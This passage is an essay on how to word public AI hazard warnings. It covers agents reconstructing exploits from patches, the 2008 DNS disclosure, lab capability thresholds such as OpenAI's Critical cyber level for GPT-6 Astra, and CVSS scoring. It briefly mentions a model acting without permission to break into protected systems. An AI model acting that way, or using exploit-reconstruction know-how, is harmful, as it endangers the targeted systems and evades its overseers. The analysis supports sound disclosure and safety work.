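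Their audit also contains some evidence that agents follow the wording they receive. In 110 tasks, the description and the published repair both pointed to a different flaw than the one that caused the recorded crash. Among passes on those tasks, 40% triggered some other flaw, compared with 3.7% where the materials were consistent. Ding and Wu caution that they did not trace how the agent reached its answers, but the simplest explanation is that the wrong descriptions led it to the wrong flaws.

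*Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) describes a test in which agents searched for 20 flaws in business software, with the product's name either hidden or visible. Showing the name raised successes from 51 to 98 out of 240. It turned 64 failures into successes but also 17 successes into failures, which suggests that what an agent already knows about a product can lead it away from a flaw as well as towards it. The net gain is large enough that a warning should not name an affected product until the flaw is fixed.

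### Details that outsiders reconstruct from a notice

A published repair gives away more than the name of a hazard class. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents only the repair for each of 100 exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on most servers. The stronger of two model settings reproduced 56 of the flaws, averaging 19 minutes and $4 per flaw, failures included. They note that repairs to the main version of Linux often take dozens of days to reach the versions people run. During that time, anyone can study the repair, so a warning that names the weakness class adds almost nothing to what attackers can already work out.

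Even before AI agents existed, some security warnings named a type of attack without giving the full method. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. Software makers released fixes together on 8 July. The public notices said that an attacker could make DNS servers store false addresses, a long-known type of attack, and that the fix made the servers' requests harder to predict. Kaminsky asked other experts not to speculate in public until he gave a talk in early August, which would have given network operators about a month to install the fix.

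The details stayed secret for 13 days. On 21 July Thomas Dullien, a security researcher who had not been told them, published a guess that was close to correct. A security company whose staff knew the details then posted a confirmation by mistake. It took the post down, but copies had spread, and attack code was public within days.

Experts already knew the attack type, so they would have learned nothing from its name alone. They learned much more from the news that someone had found a serious new way to carry it out in a system they all understood. That left few places to look for the method, and hundreds of people were able to look. The notice was probably still worth publishing, because it gave operators who acted quickly almost two weeks' head start, and they could not have protected themselves without the warning.

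AI developers can make the mistake of revealing a weakness when they announce a repair. If a company says it has strengthened a model's refusals on one narrow topic, readers learn that the earlier refusals on that topic were weak, and anyone who still has access to the older version knows what to ask it about.

### Biology, where each attempt costs more

Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment for biological weapons. An experimenter would have to give people increasingly specific hints about a weapon and score how far they got, and an ethics board would probably not approve that. Any conclusion about biological weapons therefore has to be inferred from the software results, which apply only in part.

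The main difference is how much time and money an attempt takes. A software attacker can run through 27 classes for the price of a dinner and see at once which one works. A biological attacker who picks the wrong approach may lose months in a laboratory and still not know whether the idea or the technique was at fault. Because a biological attacker cannot try everything, a hint that rules out nine approaches in ten helps more than it would in software.

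Choosing an approach is also a smaller part of the work in biology. The attacker still has to get materials and make them work, and a label does not help with that. Many of the obvious choices are already public. The US government publishes a list of the pathogens and toxins it controls most strictly. The list has fewer than 100 entries, so a warning that named one of them would give less than 7 bits of information to a reader who could have looked it up anyway. Naming an approach that appears on no list would reveal more.

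### The case that the idea is the dangerous part

The argument for taking Bostrom's idea hazards seriously starts from the claim that most conceivable ways to do harm would fail. A capable group can work out the details of a promising approach from textbooks and ordinary research, but it can't easily tell which approach is promising. Someone who tells the group which one to pursue therefore gives it the information it lacked, even without explaining how to carry it out.

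The number of bits disclosed doesn't measure this kind of danger. The conclusion of the bird-flu experiments answered a yes-or-no question, so it gave only one bit of information to a reader who had thought yes and no equally likely. But one bit can be enough to decide whether years of laboratory work are worth starting.

A critic of the argument can reply that most groups able to fill in the details could also think of the idea themselves. Specialists at a state laboratory, for example, do not need a company's press release to learn that pathogens can be dangerous. This reply is persuasive for ideas that experts consider obvious, but much less so for surprising ones, which capable people had missed or dismissed.

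Who is right depends on how hard it is to turn the idea into harm. If that takes rare skills, few people can use a bare idea and the critic is mostly right. The CyberGym results suggest that AI models have already removed much of this difficulty for software flaws, where a model can turn a short description into a working demonstration by itself. In biology a model can help with the planning, but someone still has to do the laboratory work, so the difficulty is probably falling more slowly.

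### Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme

People who worry about careless warnings often point to al-Qaeda. In a memo of April 1999, its deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote down what had drawn him to chemical and biological weapons. The journalist Alan Cullison found the memo on a computer he bought in Kabul after the Taliban fell in 2001, and published extracts from it in *The Atlantic* in 2004.

Zawahiri wrote that his side became aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them". He said Western officials and commentators had done so by repeatedly worrying aloud that the weapons were easy to make from readily available materials. In the same memo, he said he had read most of a book on the subject, which had led him to further references. He thought recruiting a specialist would be the quickest way to make progress.

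The RAND researchers connect the programme with Western biomedical publications, and the memo supports this account of where al-Qaeda looked for technical guidance. But it attributes the initial interest to public alarm. Zawahiri may have enjoyed blaming his enemies for the idea, and he might have had it anyway, since he was a trained surgeon and an international treaty had banned biological weapons since the 1970s. A single memo cannot settle that question, but this one is the nearest thing to direct testimony that warnings can attract an attacker.

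Even so, al-Qaeda made little progress with the idea. According to the 9/11 Commission, Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a degree in biology, spent several months trying to cultivate anthrax near Kandahar airport. Attention to anthrax had started the programme, but a lack of skill and materials held it back. The invasion of Afghanistan ended the work, and the group never carried out an anthrax attack.

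Zawahiri singled out the warnings' claim that the weapons were easy to make. Merely naming biological weapons would have told him only what he could have read in any newspaper. This is a problem for writers of AI warnings, because the most important thing an honest reader can learn from one is often that a model has made something easier. "Novices can now do this with our model" is close to the message that Zawahiri said had caught his attention. Leaving it out would make the warning nearly worthless, but a writer can add what the novices still failed to do, which is also true and makes the weapon less tempting.

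### When a label gives away a lot

The name of a hazard class reveals most when the finding is surprising. An attacker who already expected the finding learns nothing from the name, and professional hackers would learn little from "autonomous intrusion". If a finding would surprise experts in the field, the writer should assume that some of the danger comes from the name itself.

How much a name gives away also depends on how many possibilities it leaves. Kaminsky's notice left a handful, because it concerned one system that every expert could inspect, whereas "biological weapons assistance" leaves all of biology. The writer has to count the possibilities that remain when the name is combined with everything else that is public, including repairs, product names and the company's earlier statements.

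Finally, the name of a hazard class helps an attacker only if they can finish the search. Anyone who can pay for a capable AI agent can now do this for a flaw in widely used software, but for most biological hazards still only a small number of trained people can, and many of them would have had the idea already.

The only risk in naming a hazard that has been public for decades is that publicity may prompt a group to consider using a weapon it had only heard of. This may have happened with Zawahiri, although after the anthrax letters of 2001 and the Covid-19 pandemic, it is hard to imagine a violent group that has never thought about biology. For a newer hazard, the writer should also allow for searchers improving, because a company cannot take back a published label. Short descriptions that helped GPT-4.1 with fewer than one in ten flaws were enough for GLM-5.3 in most cases about a year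 and a half later.

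## Wording the hazard label so that it has a definite meaning

A category label that is safe to publish can still mislead readers, most often by grouping hazards that have little in common. The usual example is "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that much of the knowledge needed for a nuclear weapon is classified, that building one also requires fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Yet it grades models in three "CBRN" tiers, and the upper two concern only biological and chemical threats. A reader told that a model was in "CBRN Tier 2" would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had measured how much the model helps someone build a nuclear weapon.

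OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had a single CBRN category. The current version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has a category for biological and chemical weapons and lists nuclear and radiological weapons among areas that need more research. In a footnote, OpenAI explains that biological threats could do more harm, so it prioritizes biological tests and uses them as the indicators for the whole category. A rating of "High in biological and chemical" is therefore mostly a finding about biology.

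"Biorisk" has a similar problem. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) identifies two threat models that the word covers. In the first, a chatbot helps someone gather information and plan an attack. In the second, specialised software for biologists helps someone design a new toxin or pathogen. The two involve different software and people with different skills, so a test of one reveals little about the other. The paper's conclusion that neither posed an immediate risk is out of date because it rests on models from 2024 and earlier, but the distinction still holds.

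"Cyber" may be the vaguest label of all, because "the model has cyber capabilities" is true of models in both the lowest and highest of OpenAI's tiers for it. The lowest tier includes answering questions about publicly documented attacks, and the highest covers a model that attacks well-defended systems by itself.

### The parts of a usable label

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for biological and chemical tests drawn up after consulting 23 experts, has a criterion for this called threat relevance. To earn half credit, a developer must connect each test to a threat model that states the type of actor, the misuse vector (for example, a known or novel pathogen) and the AI ability that would help. For full credit, the developer must also explain why the test is a suitable measure of that ability and mention any major way in which it differs from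 the real threat.

The standard includes example text about novices. The table divides that text into the three parts that STREAM requires and three more that are needed because readers of a public warning cannot consult the rest of a technical report.

| Part of the label | STREAM's model text on novices |
|---|---|
| Actor and skill | A small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 |
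| Broad vector | Making one of the pathogens that the US government controls most strictly |
| AI ability that helps | PhD-level advice on specialised laboratory techniques, in an accessible form |
| Outcome | Left to the reader to infer from the kind of pathogen |
| Comparison | Missing here; the text speaks of "meaningful assistance" without a reference point |
| Strength of evidence | Given separately, as the test score that would count for or against the ability |

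The label needs to put a number on the harm, because companies use the same words for very different amounts of it. In the Preparedness Framework, "severe harm" means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The same company's Frontier Governance Framework uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

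A 2023 study shows why the comparison matters. Small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack, and the researchers concluded that such models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible. According to Peppin and colleagues, they never checked how far the students would have got with the internet alone. A RAND team later made that comparison in a similar exercise with 45 people, and the groups with a chatbot did not score significantly higher. Neither result applies to today's models, which are far stronger, but an alarming label based on the first study would have warned of a difference that nobody had measured.

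OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry is based on how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A model that helps novices no more than its predecessor did can therefore still be High. A fixed date is useful because a developer that always compared a new model with the last one could miss a large increase that arrived in small steps. But readers will assume that the comparison is with what people can use now, so a warning should give the date. Because the level depends on a comparison, help that sounds alarming can also rank low. OpenAI lists "step-by-step procedural guidance with specific parameters" among its examples for the lowest biological tier, where a model has little advantage over public sources.

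Finally, a writer can indicate the strength of the evidence with "shown", "suspected" or "cannot be ruled out". In STREAM's example, a developer decides in advance that a score below 60%, which is what novices scored, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability. A higher score would be only minor evidence that the model has the ability, because answering multiple-choice questions is easier than helping someone in a laboratory. In that case, the developer could honestly say only that the ability "cannot be ruled out".

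Developers also write that they are "treating" a model as dangerous. This describes a decision about safeguards and is compatible with any of the three, so the writer should say which one applies.

### The thresholds in force

Developers' capability thresholds are the closest thing to standard labels. The four thresholds below are the ones that concern weapons and computer attacks, so they leave out the category in OpenAI's framework for models that speed up AI research. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

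| OpenAI's label | Key words of the definition | What OpenAI undertakes |
|---|---|---|
| High, biological and chemical | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets novices create known threats | Strong security, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| Critical, biological and chemical | Helping an expert develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completing the production of a threat without human intervention | To halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
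| High, cybersecurity | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | As for High in biology, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour in large-scale internal use |
| Critical, cybersecurity | Working zero-day attacks "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or novel attacks carried out from a high-level goal alone | To halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |

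OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses nearly the same definitions but calls the levels Tier 2 and Tier 3, so the company has two names for each level. Tier 1 is the framework's lowest level, whereas on the US government's list of controlled pathogens it is the most dangerous group.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a third party's notes on the company's policy, describes the first, CB-1, as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" obtain and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The second, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the current wording means a model reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for world-leading specialists in developing such a weapon from start to finish.

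Both belong to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) says that the new version involves publishing a roadmap of safety goals and Risk Reports covering all the company's deployed models, and that the company can still pause development when the policy does not require it to. Outsiders can more easily check the halt that OpenAI attaches to its Critical level.

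Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. As worded in September 2025, the first one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons covered a model that gives people with low or medium resources enough extra help, in certain reference scenarios, to add to expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind committed to reviewing a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before releasing a model at such a level. The definition specifies who would get the help, but it groups all four kinds of weapon together and means little without the scenarios.

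"Critical" also means different things at different companies. OpenAI uses it for its top grade, while Google DeepMind uses it for every threshold, including one that resembles OpenAI's High. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that each developer's policy reflects a distinct approach. A warning that uses a threshold's name should therefore include the company's name and a short definition.

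### Three wordings for GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had Critical cyber capabilities, a conclusion it had reached the night before. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said instead that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it believed Astra met it.

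The August announcement quoted the full definition, so readers knew exactly which ability was in doubt. They could not tell how much doubt there was, because OpenAI did not say what result would have ruled the ability out. Astra might have narrowly missed being cleared, or OpenAI might already have been almost sure that Astra had the ability. Still, the announcement gave defenders more than three weeks' extra notice of a model that attackers could not yet use, which seems worth some vagueness.

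The September statement had stronger evidence. OpenAI reported that, in tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system and turned them into working attacks. However, the definition requires "many" critical systems, and the post describes two. Browsers and operating systems are among the best-protected software in common use, so success there is probably some evidence that Astra could attack weaker targets. OpenAI said it based its conclusion on all the evidence together, and readers have to trust its step from two systems to many.

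The post's plain-language explanation of Critical describes the AI ability well but leaves out who or what might cause harm and what the harm would be, though OpenAI had published both. The same post lists malicious users and the model itself acting without authorisation, and the Preparedness Framework mentions the hacking of military or industrial systems. A fuller sentence would have been: "With the right tools and access, a malicious user, or the model acting without permission, could break into well-protected industrial or military systems through flaws nobody knew about."

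Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the model represented a "critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had used the word for the model's capability, and it maintained that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The mistake is understandable because the levels in the 2023 framework did grade risk. A writer can make this mistake less likely by stating both judgements in one sentence, for example that the model has a Critical capability and that the company considers the remaining risk low enough for release.

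A definite label also lets outsiders compare what a company does with what it promised. In August, OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back its largest training run until 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical. Whether its promise to halt development applied in August depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it has sometimes treated such models as having reached a threshold out of caution. It did not say in the 7 August post whether it was doing so with Astra.

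### CB-1 but not CB-2

In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that it treated Claude Opus 5 as a CB-1 model, able to help with known weapons, but not as a CB-2 model. The two thresholds describe different people as well as different weapons. CB-1 is about beginners making a weapon that already exists, and CB-2 is about a model replacing rare experts in making a new one. OpenAI's High and Critical levels for biology divide in much the same way. A newcomer might misread Anthropic's "1 but not 2" as halfway to the worst case, because the numbers look like steps on one scale.

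The word "treat" also leaves the evidence unclear. Anthropic was more open about Mythos 5, a stronger model that shares a system card with Fable 5, the version for general use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* puts Mythos 5 below CB-2 but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It adds that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A reader who saw only "below CB-2" would have missed this sentence, which is the most worrying one. It uses no category code and names the kind of actor who could benefit. An attacker learns little from it because it doesn't say what the model helps with.

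Anthropic also used plain words for Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model. The company called the model's uplift "limited" for people who otherwise could not develop such weapons, and said that it was uncertain.

Outsiders find it hard to check the CB-2 judgement. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* examined Anthropic's finding that a later model, Mythos 5.1, was below the threshold, and noted that the finding depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of expert labour. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May, three months before the model's release.

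### Definitions that change

Anthropic changed the meaning of CB-2 on 26 May 2026, shortly before it assessed Mythos 5. According to ConductAtlas, the old definition focused on helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new one requires a model that can stand in for the world's leading specialists, which seems harder to reach. Mythos 5's help to well-resourced actors might have been harder to reconcile with "below CB-2" under the old wording. Anthropic's policy page says the update "revises" the threshold to track the threat better, but ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic called it a clarification in the Claude Opus 4.8 system card. Either way, "below CB-2" refers to a different threshold in April than in June. Adding the policy's version number to the label would fix this in a few words.

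OpenAI's definitions may also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates to 2023. The GPT-6.2 system card, published in November, still used the Critical cybersecurity threshold. A day later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new safety reviews at each stage from training to release.

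At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a different kind of threshold, which all developers would share. It would rest mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Developers would have to show that they can still monitor a model before going past the first threshold. Such a number would be easier to compare across companies than "High" or "CB-1", and publishing it would give attackers no information about how to do harm. It would also give the public very little information about harm, since it doesn't specify an actor, weapon or outcome, so a warning that used it would still need a hazard label.

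### A threat model in one sentence

STREAM asks developers to state their threat models in public, while the Frontier Model Forum would share full threat models only within trusted networks. The two positions are closer than they sound. McCaslin and colleagues cite the Forum's concerns and let a developer leave out sensitive details, provided that it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that body. Their minimum is also short enough to fit into one sentence. For an imaginary model, it might read:

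"We suspect that this model could help a few people with undergraduate science training make a known biological weapon capable of killing thousands, by giving them laboratory advice they could not get from the internet. We have tested the advice only on paper."

This wording contains STREAM's three required elements, plus an outcome, a comparison and the strength of the evidence. It omits everything that would turn a threat model into a plan, such as the agent, the materials and the order of the work. "Laboratory advice" is broad enough to cover most of what a novice would need. The stage at which the model helped most belongs with the restricted facts, as in the invented trial. The last clause also limits the attention hazard.

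A sentence this short cannot show that the threat model is realistic. Someone who thinks undergraduates would fail for reasons the developer has overlooked has no published reasoning to dispute. Biosecurity experts made the same complaint about secrecy in general. An outside body that has read the full version can help by saying publicly whether it found the reasoning sound, as well as confirming that it received the document.

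The sentence also covers only novice attackers. Readers could take it as reassurance about trained specialists, whom the developer may not have studied. If the developer hasn't studied them, a second sentence is worth adding: "We have not tested whether the model helps experts."

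## How software vulnerability scores state severity without exploit details

Even a well-worded label leaves readers to judge how serious a hazard is. People who publicly report software flaws have faced the same problem for two decades, and most of them add a severity score, which they compute from stated attributes of the flaw. They usually use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which grades flaws from 0 to 10. An advisory council to the US government commissioned CVSS in 2003, and FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports security incident teams, took it over in 2005.

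Readers can check how a scorer arrived at a CVSS score. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to include its vector string, a line of abbreviations that records every attribute the scorer chose. The string covers what an attacker needs and what a successful attack achieves, but has no field for how the attack works.

### The eight base metrics

FIRST calls the attributes "metrics", and the score that most people see comes from eight "base" metrics. The table lists them from version 3.1, which dates from 2019 and is still widely used. The numbers are the constants that go into the formula.

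| Base metric | What the scorer decides | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | From where an attacker can reach the flaw | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | What kind of account the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
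| User interaction | Whether someone else has to act, for example by opening a file | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the harm can cross a security boundary into other components | Unchanged or changed |
| Confidentiality | How much information the attacker can read | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Integrity | How much the attacker can alter | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Availability | How far the attacker can shut the system down | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

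Scope has no numeric value of its own. If scope changes, the scorer uses a slightly different formula and higher constants for low and high privileges.

### Working out a score of 9.8

Suppose an attacker can reach a flaw over a network and exploit it reliably, without an account or any action by a user. The attacker can then read everything in the affected system, alter it and shut it down, but cannot get beyond it. The scorer works in four steps:

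- Combine the three effects: 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 0.915.
- Multiply by 6.42 to get the impact: 5.87.
- Multiply the other four constants together and by 8.22 to get the exploitability: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89.
- Add the two, cap the sum at 10 and round up to one decimal place: 9.76 becomes 9.8.

The vector string for this flaw starts with the version number, followed by what the attacker needs (`AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N`), then the scope and the three effects (`S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H`). If the attack worked only when a user opened a file, the last 0.85 in the third step would become 0.62, exploitability would fall to 2.84, and the sum of 8.71 would round up to 8.8. FIRST's optional word scale runs from Low through Medium and High to Critical, which starts at 9.0, so this change would lower the flaw from Critical to High. The next table shows other single changes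 to the same flaw.

| Change to the 9.8 flaw | Impact | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user must act | 5.87 | 2.84 | 8.8 |
| The attacker needs an ordinary account | 5.87 | 2.84 | 8.8 |
| The attacker must already have access to the machine | 5.87 | 2.52 | 8.4 |
| Success depends on outside conditions | 5.87 | 2.22 | 8.1 |
| The attacker can read everything but alter or stop nothing | 3.60 | 3.89 | 7.5 |
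| The attacker can shut the system down but read or alter nothing | 3.60 | 3.89 | 7.5 |

The last two rows show why FIRST insists on including the vector string with the score. A flaw that leaks a hospital's patient records and one that takes its booking system offline both score 7.5, so a reader who has only the number can't tell them apart.

Nobody has explained why the constants in the CVSS formula are 8.22 or 0.62 rather than other numbers. FIRST's specialists described a set of real flaws with the CVSS metrics and graded the severity of each, and mathematicians at the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche then adjusted a formula until it roughly reproduced the grades. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) tested the formula in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* by asking 12 members of the CVSS group to rank 66 common vector strings. The published scores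 differed from the closest scale consistent with the experts' combined ranking by 0.13 points on average and by at most 0.40.

The experts belong to the group that maintains CVSS, so the test shows that the formula reproduces its makers' opinions, not that those opinions predict damage. Mell and colleagues also concede that the arithmetic has no justification as measurement and defend the scores only as a ranking. The experts judge a flaw that scores 8 to be worse than one that scores 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad.

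### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST released CVSS version 4.0 on 1 November 2023. It splits the old attack complexity metric in two. Attack complexity now covers the effort of getting past defences, and a new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions that must already hold in the target. Version 4.0 also distinguishes passive user interaction, such as viewing a page, from active interaction, such as dismissing a warning.

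CVSS version 4.0 has no scope metric. Scorers instead rate the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any systems the attacker can reach from it, so readers can see which systems are harmed. Version 4.0 also removed the scoring formula. According to CERT/CC's *CVSS v4*, scorers sort the metric values into six sets, and the combined result determines the score.

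FIRST also introduced names that show which metrics went into a score. CVSS-B means base metrics alone, and CVSS-BTE adds threat and environmental metrics. The names address a common misuse, in which many readers took the base score for the whole assessment.

### Microsoft replaces its summaries with attributes

In November 2020, Microsoft replaced the written summaries in its monthly notices of repaired flaws with a title and a table of CVSS values. Until then, a typical notice had briefly described what was wrong, what an attacker would have to do and what the update changed. The new format was close to a public trial of whether attributes can replace a description.

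Lisa Olson, a senior security program manager at the company, explained the change in a blog post. She called CVSS an industry standard and a precise way to describe a flaw, and she compared an old summary with its replacement line by line. The old text for a Windows kernel flaw said that an attacker would have to log on and run a specially crafted program. The new notice conveyed the same information with "Attack Vector: Local". She concluded that there "wasn't much to" the old descriptions, "though they were comforting".

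Olson had a good case for flaws like that one. Her second example, a flaw in the SharePoint document system, supported it even more strongly, because the old summary didn't mention that a second user must interact with the malicious content. The CVSS table included that requirement because a scorer has to fill in every field.

Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a Trend Micro programme that buys reports of flaws from researchers, reviewed the first batch of 112 repairs on the day it came out. In *The November 2020 Security Update Review*, Childs (2020) agreed that an accurate CVSS entry is enough for routine flaws, but he listed others for which it was not. Two of those became test cases.

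The first was a flaw in Windows' Network File System, which lets computers share files. It scored 9.8. Childs could infer from the attributes that an attacker could exploit it over a network without a user's help, so he advised readers to treat it as "wormable" until they learned otherwise. A wormable flaw lets an attack spread from machine to machine by itself. The score was enough to warn network administrators, but not enough for them to determine whether their own setup was at risk or whether anything short of the update would protect them.

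The second was a "security feature bypass" in Hyper-V, software that runs several virtual computers on one machine. The attributes were again alarming, since the attack had low complexity and required no account or user action, but Microsoft rated the flaw Important, one step below Critical. Nobody outside Microsoft could tell from the notice which security feature the attack bypassed or what an attacker gained by doing so. Childs had the same question about a bypass in Kerberos, the system Windows networks use to check identities. He wanted to know whether to switch on other defences while the updates rolled out.

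Other critics worried about who reads these notices. Bob Huber, chief security officer at Tenable, told SC Magazine that the people applying the updates are often IT staff who shouldn't have to "decipher raw CVSS data". Chris Goettl of Ivanti said that "User Interaction: Required" means little to an administrator compared with a sentence explaining that the attacker must persuade someone to open a file or click a link. He suggested keeping the CVSS table and adding context where a flaw needed it. Lamar Bailey of Tripwire thought companies might have to rely more on outside experts. These security firms sell that sort of help, so their complaint ran, if anything, against their commercial interest.

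Microsoft replied in December in another post by Olson. She wrote that many of the old summaries had reused stale text and that people seldom read them. For all three flaws Childs had singled out, she pointed readers to FAQs. The one for the Hyper-V flaw described the route of attack and the affected configurations. Microsoft also restored a written summary to the Kerberos notice, which had "raised a bunch of questions".

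Olson now also gave a security reason, which she had not given in November. The company wanted to give customers useful information without describing a flaw "in such detail that helps our adversaries build an exploit". This does not fit well with her earlier argument, because if the old summaries contained as little as she had said, removing them kept very little from attackers.

The final arrangement was close to what Goettl had proposed, with attributes for every flaw and prose for the unusual ones. Childs did want some detail about methods, and told SC Magazine that the notices didn't explain how an attacker might use a flaw. But he and the other critics also wanted to know what an attack would do and when it mattered, which a writer can usually explain in a sentence. Naming the feature that an attacker can bypass narrows the search for the flaw, and in the experiments with AI agents,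 knowing a flaw's location helped more than knowing its weakness class. But anyone could already search for the flaw by comparing the repaired files with the old ones.

### What a base score leaves out

FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states the main limit of the base score in a heading, which says that it "Measures Severity, not Risk". Scorers assume a reasonable worst case and an attacker who has already found the flaw. They don't estimate how likely an attack is, and they can't know whether a particular reader uses the affected software. The Network File System flaw was rated 9.8 even for companies that had never switched that service on.

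CVSS has optional metrics for both gaps, and in version 3.1 they can change a score substantially. If the 9.8 flaw has an official repair (a multiplier of 0.95) and nobody has written code to exploit it (0.91), its score falls to 8.5. But NIST, the US standards institute, publishes only base scores in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where many organisations look them up, so readers who want the lower score must calculate it themselves.

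Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, measured how a security team would fare if it relied on base scores alone. They took 38,368 flaws that the NVD published between mid-March and the end of December 2025 and reconstructed each one's scores as they stood 30 days after publication. They assumed the team could examine 5% of the flaws, or 1,919. Over the following 180 days, 40 of the 38,368 entered the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

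Picking the flaws with the highest CVSS scores caught 5 of the 40, compared with about 2 for picking at random. So many flaws scored exactly 9.8 that a tie-breaking rule favouring the earliest published filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places. Even the luckiest tie-breaking would have caught only 9.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also run by FIRST, caught 16. EPSS uses a machine-learning model to estimate the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. The model uses data such as the software's maker, the flaw's age, its online mentions and any public attack code, and it updates the estimate daily. The score doesn't account for how much damage an attack would do or what defences a reader has.

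The advantage may not be stable. Among flaws published in the first quarter of 2026, the CVSS list included 4 of the 11 that were exploited and the EPSS list included 3, which is too few to rank the two methods. In 2025, more than half of the exploited flaws were on neither list. FIRST has since moved to a newer EPSS model, which the study does not cover.

The two scores can differ widely for the same flaw. A week after publication, one flaw from December 2025 had a CVSS score of 9.9 from an outside provider and an EPSS probability of only 3.5%. By day 30, the NVD's own analysts had scored it 8.8, too low for the CVSS list, while its EPSS probability had risen to 63.8%. It entered the catalogue of exploited flaws in March.

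Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) are more critical of EPSS in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*. They found that fewer than 20% of the flaws in the government's catalogue had ever exceeded a 50% EPSS probability before they were added. That threshold is demanding, though, since in the larger study a probability of 3.5% was enough to put the December flaw among the top 5% after a week. A low EPSS figure can therefore be a useful warning relative to other flaws, but a reader who sees "3.5%" by itself will probably relax. Outsiders also can't recompute an EPSS figure as they can a CVSS score, because FIRST doesn't release the model or its underlying data.

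Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) gives the reader a recommended action instead of a number. In the version used by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a defender answers four questions:

- Is anyone exploiting the flaw, or is there at least a public demonstration?
- Would an attacker gain partial or total control of the software?
- Can attackers automate the early stages of the attack?
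- How much do the organisation's essential work and the public's well-being depend on the affected system?

The answers lead through a decision tree to one of four outcomes. "Track" means repairing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" means doing the same with closer monitoring. "Attend" means repairing it sooner and involving supervisors, and "Act" means repairing it as soon as possible and informing the organisation's leaders. The fourth question depends on the reader's own situation, so a publisher can't answer it for everyone, and two organisations can correctly reach different outcomes for the same flaw.

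Koscinski and colleagues found very little agreement among CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and a fourth system across 600 Microsoft flaws, and they treat this as a problem for teams that have to choose one. Some of the disagreement is expected, since attackers can be unlikely to exploit a severe flaw and can favor a mild one. It becomes a problem when a publisher prints one of these grades without saying what it measures.

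### What an attacker learns from a vector string

An attacker who reads the 9.8 string above learns that the flaw is worth exploiting, because it can be exploited reliably over the network without a password and gives full control. The string doesn't include where in the program the flaw is or what input triggers it.

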